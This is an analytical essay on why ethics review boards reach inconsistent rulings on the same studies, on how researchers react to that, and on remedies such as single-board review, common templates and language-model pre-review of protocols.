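A vague rule allows several answers, and Laura Stark, who studies how boards make decisions, thinks a board often chooses among them based on its own past decisions. In the National Academies' workshop summary *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, Stark says that members rarely discussed a protocol by applying broad rules such as the Common Rule. They compared it with cases they had already decided, which Stark calls local precedents.

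Suppose Ashby once approved a survey that asked about suicidal thoughts, and nothing went wrong. Corley approved a similar one, and a distressed student's parents complained to the university president. When the new drinking survey arrives, each board treats its own earlier case as precedent, and they reach opposite rulings under the same regulations.

For *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), Stark recorded the meetings of three boards for a year and interviewed a national sample of chairs. In an interview with Inside Higher Ed about the book, Stark also describes how eighteen boards responded in "very different" ways to an invented proposal to test whether companies screen former convicts differently by race. This fits the idea of local precedents, but it would also fit most of the other explanations, because the boards differed in many ways besides their past cases. The observations of meetings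 are better evidence, though the three boards may have been unusually thoughtful about their work. Stark found them by going back to chairs who had seemed keen to help, after six other boards had refused.

According to Stark, survey researchers have tended to blame uneven resources for the differences, which implies that boards with more staff, time and training would make more similar rulings. Resources probably matter, but English committees share one coordinating body and its guidance, and they still raised mostly different concerns in the test exercises.

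Precedents can keep a board's own rulings consistent, but only if its members remember them. Stark expects a board whose members rarely change to settle into fixed habits and notice a narrow range of problems. A board with high turnover is likely to rule differently on similar studies over time, because members who remember the earlier rulings have left.

Several of Klitzman's interviewees traced their boards' caution to federal audits, or to shutdowns of research at their institutions, in the previous 10 to 15 years, a period also called "The Reign of Terror". Injured participants have also sued boards and their individual members. Stark adds that because institutions remain legally accountable for their researchers' work, many strictly interpret the duty to consider local attitudes. Some demands that boards justify by appealing to the community may therefore come from fear of liability.

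Fear of liability may also explain why boards insist on their own standard wording. One research team described in the Petrie-Flom post reported spending more than $100,000 in staff time, mainly on exchanges with local boards that wanted to add their own boilerplate to consent forms. A board might want its own wording because its lawyers wrote it or because it has always used it. The evidence for fear of liability is mostly what board members say about themselves and one another. A stronger test would compare the same board's rulings before and after an audit.

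### Members' values

Board members also bring their own views about what research is for. *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 1993) describes a 1991 survey in which Allan Kimmel asked psychologists to weigh the ethical costs and benefits of hypothetical studies. Those who stressed the costs were mostly women who had recent doctorates in fields such as counselling and worked in service-oriented jobs. Those who stressed the benefits were mostly men who had held doctorates in basic psychology for longer and worked in research.

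Kimmel's respondents were not necessarily board members, and their sex, training and jobs were correlated, so the survey can't show which of these caused the differences. Shah's team found no significant link between a chair's risk ratings and the chair's sex or profession. But chairs aged 60 or over were more likely than those under 50 to choose a lower risk category for four procedures, including a single blood draw. The estimates are very imprecise. For the blood draw, the older chairs' odds of choosing a lower category could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27 times as high.

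The best-known evidence on the role of values is an experiment published in 1985 by Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin. They sent about 150 university boards invented proposals for studies of hiring discrimination. The proposals treated participants the same way but varied in political sensitivity. Some concerned discrimination by race or sex, including "reverse discrimination" against white men, and others less contentious traits such as height and weight. Boards rejected the sensitive proposals about twice as often. Boards are not supposed to weigh a study's effects on public policy, so political sensitivity alone should not have made approval harder.

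Because the proposals were otherwise matched, the experiment is good evidence that a study's subject affects rulings. It is weaker evidence that values explain why boards differ, because boards that were all equally wary of political trouble would be biased in the same direction and could still reach the same rulings. But a shared bias can also make boards disagree more often. If each board independently has a 10 percent chance of rejecting an uncontroversial proposal and a 20 percent chance of rejecting a matched sensitive one, the chance that two boards disagree rises from 18 percent to 32 percent.

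Ceci and colleagues also reported, in Rosnow and colleagues' summary, that one university often approved without changes a proposal that a nearby university in the same city amended or refused. The two universities may have different students, but they share state law and much of a community. Their disagreement more plausibly comes from differences in the boards' members, past cases and rules of thumb than from local conditions.

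### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein offer a way to measure such differences in their book *Noise* (2021). Noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same case, whereas bias is error in one direction. Level noise arises because some judges are stricter than others across all cases. Pattern noise arises because judges react differently to particular cases, so a generally lenient judge may be severe about fraud. Part of pattern noise is stable, and the rest is occasion noise, which arises when the same judge would have ruled differently on another day.

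Suppose that Ashby and Corley each rate the risk of two studies on a scale from 0 to 10, by averaging their members' scores.

| | Ashby | Corley | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking survey | 2.2 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Blood-sample study | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Average | 3.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Corley is the stricter board overall. Its average rating is 1.2 points above 5, and Ashby's is 1.2 below, so the level noise is 1.2. If strictness were the only difference, Ashby would rate both studies 3.8 and Corley would rate both 6.2. The actual ratings each differ from these by 1.6 points, because Corley worries more about surveys and Ashby worries more about blood. The pattern noise is therefore 1.6.

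The total scatter measures how far ratings typically fall from the average for the same study. The four distances are 2.8, 2.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Their squares average 4.0, and the square root of that is 2.0. The same total comes from squaring the two kinds of noise and adding them:

1.2² + 1.6² = 1.44 + 2.56 = 4.00 = 2.0²

The squares of 1.2 and 1.6 add up to the square of 2.0. Adding the two numbers directly would give 2.8, which is too high because the two effects sometimes offset each other. On the blood study, Corley's general strictness adds 1.2 points and its relaxed attitude to blood takes off 1.6, so Corley ends up close to the average. A reform would achieve more by getting the boards to agree about which studies are riskier, which would reduce the scatter from 2.0 to 1.2 even if their overall strictness still differed. Making them equally strict overall would reduce it only to 1.6.

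One round of reviews isn't enough to separate occasion noise from the stable part of pattern noise. Corley may always be harsh on surveys, or its most anxious member may have happened to attend that month. If Corley and Ashby rated the same studies repeatedly and the occasion noise was 0.96, the stable pattern noise would be 1.28, because the squares of the two add up to 2.56.

The suspected causes should produce different kinds of noise. Fear of another audit should make a board stricter about everything, which is level noise. Precedents and members' views on particular subjects should produce stable pattern noise. Chance should produce occasion noise. Vague rules let all of these causes affect rulings more. Real local differences can also look like pattern noise, so researchers need to account for them before calling the remaining variation noise.

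There is some evidence of occasion noise on boards. In Relias Media's article on consistency, Hedrick says that one reviewer may accept the wording of a consent form and another may ask for more detail a week later. One US board also ruled differently on the same study for two sites. Stark's account of meetings suggests how chance can affect rulings. Members arrive with disagreements, the most persuasive win over the others, and the vote is almost always unanimous. If a persuasive member misses a meeting, the whole board may reach a different ruling, and the unanimous vote will not show that the decision was close.

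### An experiment to separate the causes

A researcher could separate these causes by sending the same invented protocols to many boards and varying one feature at a time. Suppose 40 boards each review 12 protocols, all set at an invented university. The researcher describes the university's students, state law and counselling service, then resends three of the protocols six months later with the names and minor details changed.

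Differences between the boards' average ratings would measure level noise, and differences between a board's rulings on a repeated protocol would measure occasion noise. The researcher could then introduce each of the following changes at randomly chosen boards.

| Suspected cause | What the researcher varies | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Local facts | Whether the university has a weekend counsellor | Rulings change with the fact, and boards told the same fact agree |
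| Vague rules | Whether the board receives worked examples of minimal risk | Boards with the examples agree more closely |
| Precedents | Whether the board first reads a lenient or a strict past ruling | Boards follow the ruling they read |
| Fear of liability | Whether an injured participant has just sued the university | Boards that learn of the lawsuit are stricter about everything |
| Members' values | Whether the study's subject is politically sensitive | Rulings on the sensitive version vary with members' politics |
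| Chance | Nothing, when the protocol returns | Boards contradict their own earlier rulings |

A negative result in some rows would be hard to interpret, because reading one past ruling is a weak substitute for years of a board's own cases, and an imaginary lawsuit would not worry board members much. As in the English exercises, the boards might also know that they were taking part in a test. The comparison by Angell and colleagues comes closest to the core of this design, but no committee reviewed the same application twice, so stable differences between committees can't be separated from chance.

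Comparing boards within one university would be an easier test. Two boards at Ohio State share a campus, a state law and a legal department, so local facts and fear of liability should affect them about equally. If they disagreed over the same protocols nearly as often as boards at different universities do, these factors would explain little of the variation. If they agreed much more often, something they share must matter, and researchers could then check whether it was the campus, the lawyers or a common set of past rulings.

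## Whether researchers come to see review as arbitrary

A research team rarely learns why two boards disagreed. The cause may be a past scare or an absent member, but the team sees only the boards' decision letters. Critics of inconsistent rulings think such experiences weaken researchers' belief that review follows principle. For that to happen, researchers must notice the difference, blame it on something other than principle, and extend that judgment to boards in general. Psychologists have studied how people react to inconsistent treatment in courts, workplaces and laboratories, but the evidence about review boards mostly covers complaints, opinions and costs.

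### Consistency as a rule of fair procedure

Research on procedural justice examines how people judge the way an authority reaches a decision, rather than the decision itself. In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people in a legal dispute consider a procedure fair when they can try to influence the outcome by voicing their concerns. Gerald Leventhal later proposed a longer set of rules, which according to *Organizational Justice* include consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, a way to correct errors, and ethical conduct. *Anger at Observing Inconsistency* (2024), which is about referees, reports that other researchers have called consistency the most important of these rules.

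Allan Lind and Tom Tyler concluded that people's judgments about procedure strongly affect whether they obey authorities and accept laws, and often matter more than outcomes, according to Duke University's *Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, explain compliance partly by legitimacy, which combines a felt obligation to obey with trust in the authority. If they are right, a team that considers Brant's board fair will drop the question on suicidal thoughts even if nobody would check, while a team that considers the board unfair may look for a way round its ruling.

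Review boards are the kind of authority this research covers best. *Governing amid diversity* points out that almost all the supporting studies concerned local authorities with whom people had personal experience. The effect is disputed for more distant authorities. James Gibson concluded from survey data that people's views of how fairly the US Supreme Court decides cases did not influence whether they accepted an unpopular group's right to demonstrate. Tyler and Rasinski rejected that conclusion in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy* after reanalysing the data to allow for indirect effects of fairness.

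The consistency rule most naturally applies to a single authority that treats two people differently, as Brant does when its chair demands paper signatures and its deputy doesn't. Ashby and Corley are separate authorities, so a researcher could find their different rulings annoying but not unfair, as a driver might find different speed limits in two states. Researchers are more likely to expect boards to agree if they see them as branches of one system. That view is natural in England, where one body runs all the committees, and reasonable in the United States, where boards apply the same federal text.

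People may also care less about consistency in some settings than in others. Tyler reported in *What is procedural justice?* that the meaning of fair procedure varied with the situation and not with the characteristics of the people involved, so findings from courts may not carry over to review boards. Consistency can conflict with other parts of fairness. *Pitfalls of administering justice in an inconsistent world* (2011) gives the example of officials needing to adapt rules to new information. If last year's survey distressed many of Corley's students, the board should treat this year's survey differently, even if that looks unfair to the new team.

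### Experiments on unequal treatment

*How do people react to negative procedures?* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments on people whom an experimenter had treated worse than someone else. In one, the experimenter let another participant give an opinion but refused to let some participants do so. Those denied a say reacted worst when the experimenter and the favoured participant both belonged to a different group from their own, which made favouritism a plausible explanation. In the other, participants reacted worst when the experimenter had expressed a bias towards someone else, but only if they were also denied a say.

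Inconsistent treatment therefore seems to do the most harm when people can attribute it to bias. Suppose Corley refuses the drinking survey. If the team thinks the board is cautious about everything, it may complain but accept the decision. If the team believes Corley readily approves drug trials that bring the university money, the same refusal will look much worse. A chance to reply might soften the reaction in either case.

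Kaufmann, Ingrams and Jacobs (2021), in *Being consistent matters*, tested how applying rules consistently affects perceived red tape, using a survey experiment about a federal summons for jury duty. American participants perceived less red tape when officials applied the rules consistently, and also when the outcome was favourable. Consistency reduced perceived red tape more when the outcome was favourable. So consistent rulings might reduce perceived red tape less for a team that every board has refused than for one that every board has approved.

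Neither experiment involved a review board, and the participants had far less at stake than a researcher whose grant is running out. The jury experiment also shows why complaints about boards are hard to interpret. If nine boards approve a team's study and one refuses it, either the inconsistency or the refusal itself could damage the team's trust. Teams that all ten boards refused are rare, but they would help to separate the two explanations because they had a worse outcome but were treated consistently.

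### What surveys of researchers measured

The 1970s survey of boards at 61 institutions is still the largest direct source on researchers' opinions. It interviewed more than 2,000 researchers whose proposals the boards had reviewed and over 800 board members. *Research Involving Human Subjects* (Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum, 1978) reported general support for the system along with substantial criticism. According to the National Academies summary, researchers and members tended to view a board less favourably if it often asked for more information or changes.

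The table gives the percentage of each group that agreed, at least to some extent, with two statements.

| Group | Review has improved the science done here | The board makes judgments it is not qualified to make |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | 69% | 43% |
| Behavioural and social researchers | 55% | 49% |
| Biomedical board members | 78% | 28% |
| Behavioural and social board members | 62% | 21% |

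Almost half of the behavioural and social researchers thought their board overreached. But in every group, 96 to 99 percent agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent. Many researchers evidently doubted a board's competence while still valuing its work. Calling a board incompetent is also different from calling it arbitrary, since a board that misunderstands sampling can apply its principles faithfully and still reach the wrong decision.

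The link between demands and dislike is plausible, but it does not show that inconsistency caused the dislike. The researchers were judging the board that had reviewed their own proposals, and most had no reason to know how another board would have ruled, so they could dislike a strict board without noticing that it was stricter than others. It is also uncertain whether the demands caused the dislike, because a board may demand more changes where researchers write careless protocols or propose riskier studies.

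The 1978 report of the national commission that paid for the survey preferred local boards to regional or national ones, partly because local boards could work closely with researchers and apply policies fairly to them. This reasoning relies on Thibaut and Walker's idea that fairness requires giving people a say. That idea can conflict with Leventhal's rule of consistency, because a distant board that treats everyone alike may give each researcher less chance to speak.

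Local boards have not always offered that chance either. In the 1970s survey, half the boards had no provision for researchers to appeal, and only a quarter said that researchers always attended the meetings about their projects. The National Academies panel's staff later checked university websites, and 72 percent of them mentioned no way for researchers to meet the board in person.

Boards can also differ without causing much discontent among researchers. In Robert Cleary's 1987 survey, university boards disagreed about written consent, yet 16 heads of political science departments described their experience of review as positive and four as negative. Only three of 29 reported significant problems. The boards had approved 159 political science protocols unchanged and 22 after changes, and refused none, so few of these researchers had much reason to resent review.

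Polito, Cribbs and colleagues came closer to answering this question in *Navigating the institutional review board approval process*, a survey of investigators at 36 sites that had applied to join the same observational study of intensive care. The boards' classifications of the study ranged from exempt to requiring full board review, and approval took between five days and five and a half months. On a ten-point scale of difficulty in getting approval, the median rating was 2 among the experienced investigators, who made up three quarters of the group, and 4 among the less experienced.

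Experience may have taught investigators what their board wanted, or boards may have trusted people they already knew. The second explanation would worry anyone who thinks a ruling shouldn't depend on who is applying. Either way, Polito and colleagues measured difficulty, and someone can find a process difficult without finding it arbitrary.

The most recent survey, *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* (Noronha, Cherian and colleagues, 2026), asked more directly about conflict between committees. In India, each site's committee normally reviews a multi-site trial separately. The survey covered 106 researchers and 136 committee members with experience of such trials. Researchers listed conflicting recommendations among their difficulties. When asked what hampers committees, 42 percent of the researchers and 32 percent of the committee members chose the difficulty of harmonising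 recommendations with other committees. Only 21 percent of the researchers and 31 percent of the members wanted to keep separate review at every site.

This is good evidence that many of the respondents found conflicting rulings a nuisance, but weaker evidence that they had stopped believing in review, since 45 percent of the researchers called committees very effective and another 40 percent somewhat effective. Most of the researchers (72 percent) also thought that if one site's committee took the lead for all sites, its decisions could seem unilateral to the other committees.

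The Indian survey's percentages may not hold for Indian researchers in general. Noronha and colleagues got replies from about 12 percent of the people they invited directly, and they also asked recipients to pass the survey on to their contacts. People with strong opinions about ethics review were probably more likely to answer. The team ran the survey only once, so it can't show whether anyone's opinion had changed.

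### Petersen's hypertension trial

Most researchers deal with one board at a time. Those who see many rulings on one protocol usually coordinate multi-site studies, and they write most of the complaints. Laura Petersen, a physician at the Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centre in Houston, is one of them. Petersen's team wanted to test whether bonuses would lead VA hospitals to follow guidelines on high blood pressure more closely. The team planned to divide hospitals into four groups, with bonuses for individual doctors, for teams, for both or for nobody.

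The team sought approval at 17 sites. According to Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns*, 14 boards eventually approved the trial, and all 14 rated it minimal risk. Every site required additional submissions. Review took more than 27 months and, by Petersen's estimate, cost nearly $170,000 in staff time, or about $10,000 for each of the 17 sites. The estimate excludes the salaries of Petersen and the sites' lead investigators.

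Petersen's own board had no objection, and one board used expedited review. Another board thought it unethical to pay people for doing what their job already required. Some boards wanted the hospitals to tell patients about the trial, although the doctors and hospitals were the trial's subjects. The team offered to put up flyers, but one board insisted on notifying each patient individually, which the team feared would bias the results and might expose the doctors' identities. That board finally refused the trial because of the risk to patients.

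The sites that remained were more likely to be academic medical centres and specialty hospitals, which treat more complicated patients. Petersen had wanted results that would apply to rural and community hospitals, which provide much of the country's health care. The review process therefore affected what the trial could show, and losing the other sites would have mattered even if every board had ruled without error.

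Petersen concluded, "I don't really think there's a good justification for having such variation." Petersen perceived inconsistency but did not quite call the boards arbitrary. Instead, Petersen explained that boards had little experience of this kind of study and suggested consulting statisticians and specialists in health services.

The case is also some evidence against the argument that boards look arbitrary because their reasons are hidden, since these boards had stated some of theirs. Petersen read those reasons and thought they were wrong, asking how following a national guideline could endanger patients. A board could have answered that a bonus for lowering blood pressure might tempt doctors to overtreat frail patients. Whether or not that risk was serious, the team could do little to rebut a one-line objection about "potential risk".

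How much a conflict should lower a researcher's trust depends on the study. Suppose a researcher starts with a 20 percent suspicion that boards rule on whim. On a routine questionnaire, the researcher expects two principled boards to conflict 5 percent of the time and two whimsical boards 40 percent of the time. If two boards then conflict over the questionnaire, the suspicion should rise to 67 percent:

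(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.12 = 0.67

If the study is instead a trial with opt-out consent, principled boards might conflict 40 percent of the time and whimsical ones 50 percent. The same calculation then gives a 24 percent chance that the boards are whimsical (0.10 / 0.42), so the conflict should barely change the researcher's mind. Petersen saw an ordinary study that followed a national guideline, while some of the boards saw an unfamiliar scheme for paying doctors, so the two sides could draw quite different conclusions from the same disagreement.

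### Dropping sites, writing defensively and seeking an easier board

When boards make conflicting demands, the simplest response is to do without some of the sites. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports that 91 sites sought approval for PARITY, the international study of critically ill children, and 46 obtained it and finished collecting data. Boards may not have been responsible for the loss of all the other 45.

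Researchers who persist can keep most sites in a study, but they may face long delays. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* (McCausland, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) describes an Irish study of ageing among people with intellectual disabilities. For its fourth round, the team asked 48 boards to approve the study. Most did so within 13 weeks, but six took between 21 and 47 weeks, which delayed data collection by up to 11 months and reduced one organisation's involvement. The extra time led to no changes in the protocol.

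The Irish team needed 18 months to get approval from all the local boards in the first round. In later rounds, many boards were willing to consider the host university's approval and a letter about what had changed instead of a full application. McCausland and colleagues attribute the quick approvals partly to relationships built over those years. Repeated contact with many boards seems to have produced cooperation here, although a team that had lost faith in review might have given up and never written about it.

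Other teams try to prevent objections. In the quality improvement study that Patel and colleagues described, the coordinators gave 14 sites template answers and forms. The boards took an average of 14 days to approve the study, but the site investigators had taken an average of 45 days to submit it. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the regulations may have slowed the investigators down. If so, a board's unpredictability can delay a study even before it is submitted.

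Relias Media's *Heading off headaches with multisite IRB review* describes how a research team led by Blustein divided its study into modules that sites could submit together or separately. Sites could also link records themselves and send the team data without identifiers. Blustein had noticed that board members can get into a habit of finding things to oppose, and wanted a non-adversarial relationship with them.

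Advance preparation of this kind can improve a protocol, but it can also remove good science. If the drinking-survey team has heard about Brant's objection, it may delete the question on suicidal thoughts before applying anywhere. Brant, Ashby and Corley would then all approve the survey, and a comparison of their rulings would show perfect agreement without recording the deleted question.

Small demands on wording may do disproportionate harm to a board's reputation, because researchers can more easily respect a refusal on principle. Relias Media's *IRBs tie up study with informed consent changes* reports the complaint of a researcher named Katz, whose study used an hour-long questionnaire. No board asked for changes to the questionnaire or the protocol, but one wanted the consent form to say that the team was "inviting" people to take part instead of "asking" them. The team was translating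 the form into ten languages, and Katz thought the distinction would be nearly impossible to keep in all of them.

Some researchers look for an easier board, a practice Spellecy and May describe as IRB shopping. Researchers usually have to use their own institution's board, but a multi-site team can choose which institutions to invite and quietly leave out those with strict boards.

Seeking an easier board doesn't prove that a researcher considers review arbitrary. Someone who thinks Corley is principled but strict has as much reason to go to Ashby as someone who thinks Corley decides by whim. If Corley gave a clear reason for refusing a study, the researcher who thinks it principled might redesign the study, while the other would expect a redesign to fail for some new reason and would go elsewhere anyway.

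### Measuring trust before and after a conflict

None of these studies measured the same researchers' trust before and after they received conflicting rulings, and no other published study appears to have done so. The evidence shows that conflicting rulings use up time and money, that researchers complain about them, and that unequal treatment can feel unfair in other settings. The claim that such conflicts make researchers doubt that boards follow principle is an inference from those findings.

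A direct test would be to ask teams about to submit multi-site studies how far they believe boards decide by principle, then ask them again after the rulings. The best comparison would be between teams whose boards conflicted and teams whose boards all demanded the same burdensome changes, since both groups would have reason to be annoyed. If trust fell equally in both, the burden would be a more likely cause than the conflicting rulings.

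A cheaper test would be to show several hundred researchers two boards' letters about an invented protocol. Some would read matching rulings and others conflicting ones, with or without reasons, and all would rate how principled the boards seemed. If conflicting letters lowered the ratings only when they lacked reasons, boards could protect their reputation without agreeing. If the ratings fell even when both letters gave reasons, the case for identical rulings would be stronger. The investigator should also vary how good the reasons are, because the reasons Petersen's boards gave did not persuade the person reading them.

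## Whether central boards, shared rules and test cases reduce the differences

The US government's main remedy is to have a single board review each study, so that a research team can't receive conflicting letters about it. England's Health Research Authority already sends most studies to one committee, and it has tried to make its committees rule more alike by giving them common forms and test cases. Researchers in Japan have started to test whether a language model could prepare protocols for boards to review.

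### Three American single-board rules

Since 2018, the NIH has required the multi-site studies it funds to use a single ethics board. Federal agencies added a similar requirement to the Common Rule in *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017), but gave institutions until 2020 to comply. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, proposed a similar requirement in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022).

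| | NIH policy | Common Rule | FDA proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Multi-site studies that the NIH funds | The US part of multi-site studies that a federal agency conducts or supports | The US part of multi-site studies that the FDA regulates, whoever pays |
| Main exceptions | Foreign sites; training and fellowship awards; laws or policies that require local review | Laws, including tribal laws, that require more than one board; studies for which the agency decides that a single board is unsuitable | Legal requirements; highly specialised products that need local expertise; certain drug and device studies |
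| Status in 2026 | In force | In force | Apparently not final by August |

The FDA's rule could have the largest effect, because it would cover drug companies' trials. In multi-site trials without federal funding, each hospital typically still reviews the same protocol itself, according to the trade outlet HIT Consultant.

The proposal has moved slowly. WCG, which runs commercial review boards and would probably gain business from the rule, had expected the final version in January 2026 (*Demystifying FDA Processes*). In February the regulations still allowed institutions to share a review but did not require it, according to CustomsMobile's online copy, *Cooperative research*. In June HHS published *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up early drug trials. *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), by lawyers at Ropes & Gray, described the single-board part of that plan as a "potential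 rulemaking". BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) reported that formal rulemaking can take more than a year.

Two August documents from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which supports the FDA's work, leave it unclear whether the FDA had finished its rule on single boards. *Detailed Crosswalk* (2026) lists single boards as an item on the government's 2026 regulatory agenda. The foundation's summary, *The Foundation's Role in Advancing Medical Product Development in the United States* (2026), lists a "Single IRB Rule" under final actions and guidance. The most likely explanation is that the FDA intended to finish the rule but had not yet done so.

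HHS mainly wants trials to start sooner. It estimates that board approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can delay the first patient's enrolment by up to 13 months, and it worries about losing early trials to China and Australia. If officials judge the reform by the days it saves, they may never check whether rulings on similar studies have become more alike.

The drinking survey falls outside all three rules, but Ashby, Brant and Corley could still agree to use one board.

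### How a distant board learns about a site

Suppose they choose Ashby's board. They first sign a reliance agreement, a contract in which Brant and Corley accept Ashby's ethical review and the three universities divide the remaining duties. Ashby's board approves the consent form and decides whether the survey may ask about suicidal thoughts. Brant and Corley still train their own researchers and check them for conflicts of interest. Someone must also tell Ashby's board that Brant has no counsellor on call at weekends, or the board may approve the question without knowing that it is less safe to ask there.

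The agreement between the single board and the relying institution has to settle who evaluates local circumstances. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, which was gathering evidence for the FDA, showed board members a list of duties in its interview guide, *The Single IRB Mandate*. The list assigns most duties to one party or the other, but allows either to evaluate local circumstances. That flexibility is useful, but each side might assume that the other has done the evaluation.

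*Implementing Single IRB Review of Multisite Research* describes how this worked in the pilot for the National Children's Study, a plan to follow 100,000 American children from before birth to age 21. The pilot enrolled about 6,000 children between 2009 and 2014. The team estimated that more than 100 boards had reviewed some or all of the pilot's protocol, and that many had to review it again whenever the researchers added tests for older children.

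In 2010 the NIH offered the first seven institutions three options. Three relied entirely on a board at the NIH, two shared the review with it, and two kept their own boards and exchanged rulings. The five that used the NIH board each appointed a board member, or a small group that included the lead investigator, to report on matters such as state law and institutional policy. These institutions reported whenever they submitted local recruitment materials, which took them and the NIH a lot of time. The team later recommended one report at the start, with updates once or twice a year, as the National Cancer Institute's board requires.

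The two institutions that shared the review found the arrangement confusing. They would have preferred the NIH board to consider local circumstances itself, and one of them did its own full review.

A standard report covers only what its designers thought to ask. For example, a form about state law would not have revealed that the hospital chosen for the parenting study in Klitzman's interviews took only private patients. The single board would need to ask each site a more open question, such as which people the recruitment plan was likely to miss.

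### Time, cost and quality

The seven institutions took an average of 88.6 days to sign their agreements. The three that relied entirely on the NIH board averaged 76.3 days and the two that shared the review averaged 113.5, which implies about 82 days for the two that kept their own boards. Boards approved Patel and colleagues' quality improvement study, which needed only a simple review, in an average of 14 days, so an agreement can take longer than the review it replaces.

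The savings come later, when each change to the protocol needs one review instead of dozens. Institutions that often work together can also sign a master agreement that covers all their future studies. But the seven institutions were experienced research centres with motivated investigators, and the NIH had paid for one and a half extra full-time staff to help them. Several of the people who reported the results had also worked on the project. Other institutions may find it harder, although federal rules now remove the choice that the seven spent months discussing.

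Some of the cost also moves to the institution that hosts the board. At an HHS workshop in September 2020, Ann Johnson of the University of Utah said that before its board could serve others, the university needed more staff, board members, consultants and training, as well as cover against lawsuits and computer systems that outsiders could use. In its impact analysis, *Institutional Review Boards*, the FDA still expects its rule to reduce administrative and coordination costs overall. Klitzman cites one study in which central boards reduced time, staff effort and costs, but the study did not assess the quality of the reviews.

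There is also no agreed way to assess quality. Linda Parreco of the National Cancer Institute, whose central board by then served about 2,700 institutions, told the workshop that people do not always know how to define or measure it. The Institute has developed a tool that classifies each change its board demands by the regulatory criterion the change serves. That could identify demands that serve none, such as the request that a consent form "invite" people instead of "asking" them. It would help less with Brant's demand for paper signatures, because documented consent is one of the federal criteria. It also would not show that Brant's deputy chair never asks for signatures.

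Central review saves no time or effort if local boards repeat it. In the Indian survey by Noronha and colleagues, a quarter of the researchers had submitted a trial that a joint, designated, regional or national committee had already reviewed. Of those researchers, 56 percent then faced another review, but only 14 percent of committee members with similar experience reported one. The two groups were small (about 27 researchers and 24 members) and may have been describing different trials.

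### Common templates in the English service

An authority can give all boards the same procedures instead of reducing their number. The Health Research Authority has standard operating procedures for its committees and a template that divides a review into ten areas, including the value of the research, recruitment, risks and benefits, the care of participants, and informed consent. Staff use the same headings when they write the minutes.

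Trace and Kolstoe found that, with these templates in use, some committees still raised three or four times as many themes as others on the same study. Staff said that some minute-takers dislike the template and would rather record a discussion in the order it happened.

This is not a fair test of the templates, because no comparable English committees worked without them. Committees might have differed even more before the Authority introduced the headings. But a heading has a limited effect. A heading for informed consent would prompt both Ashby and Brant to discuss how students will agree to take the survey, and they could still disagree about whether a tick-box is enough.

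Guidance that answers such a question should do more if committees use it, but in several of the English exercises they did not refer to guidance on the topic they were reviewing. In India, Noronha and colleagues found that 86 percent of researchers and 89 percent of committee members thought new guidelines could improve decisions, and 94 percent of members expected special training to help. The respondents had not yet seen the guidelines when they made these predictions.

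### Feedback from test cases

The Health Research Authority also sends the results of its test exercises to the committees that took part, so that each can see how it compares with the others. If this feedback worked, the committees' reviews should become more alike over time. But in the nineteenth and twentieth exercises, which Trace and Kolstoe analysed, committees still disagreed about most of the issues they raised.

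The average consistency score was higher in the second, but that is not evidence of learning, because the first used a more contentious study. Trace and Kolstoe offered their score as a benchmark for testing future remedies. Their paper doesn't compare the same committees before and after feedback, so it can't show whether feedback reduces later differences.

Even a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Suppose a committee raises twice as many concerns as usual at a test meeting because its most anxious member attends, and the Authority responds by arranging training. At the next exercise that member is away and the committee raises about the usual number of concerns, so the training appears to have worked. The committee would probably have returned to normal without it, because extreme results that are partly due to chance tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

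To allow for this, the Authority could have forty committees review one study, send the comparison to twenty of them chosen at random, and then give all forty a second study. If the twenty that received feedback agreed more closely than the other twenty on the second study, the feedback would be the likely reason. Experts would also need to check which concerns those committees had stopped raising, because the consistency score would rise whether they had dropped trivial corrections or a real danger that other committees had missed.

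### Language models that read the protocol first

Japanese boards differ in both what they ask for and how they write their comments. Some write only "no issues", while others work through a study's aims, design, risks and benefits in order. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT could extract the main points from Japanese research protocols and consent forms before a board meets. They want to build a tool that supports board members and explains its findings but leaves the rulings to them.

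The team built four customised versions of ChatGPT. One extracted a study's aims and background, and another its design. The other two extracted the risks and benefits to participants, one from the protocol and one from the consent form. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and one assessor compared every result with the original text. Both models were fully accurate on the design and on the risks and benefits in all ten runs. On aims and background, GPT-4o was fully accurate eight times and GPT-4 three times, and the remaining results were partly accurate. One mistake was to shorten "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". "BS" marks a biosimilar, a close copy of the original drug, so a board member who relied on the summary could have misunderstood which drug patients would receive.

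Fukataki and colleagues rated the repeatability of both models as high on every task, but their measure is weak evidence of this. They called a task highly repeatable if at least eight of the ten results agreed fully or partly with the source document. That measures accuracy again, more leniently, rather than whether the ten results agreed with one another. GPT-4's summaries of aims and background earned the top rating although seven of the ten contained some discrepancy.

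Comparing instructions gives better evidence of repeatability. With customised instructions, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants every time. With ordinary instructions, it listed between three and eight, with an average of 5.3, and sometimes included the protection of personal information, which is a duty of the researchers rather than a benefit of taking part. So if Ashby and Corley each wrote their own instructions, the software could give their members different accounts of the same study. If every board used the same instructions, the accounts would be more alike, but all the boards could miss a risk that the software missed.

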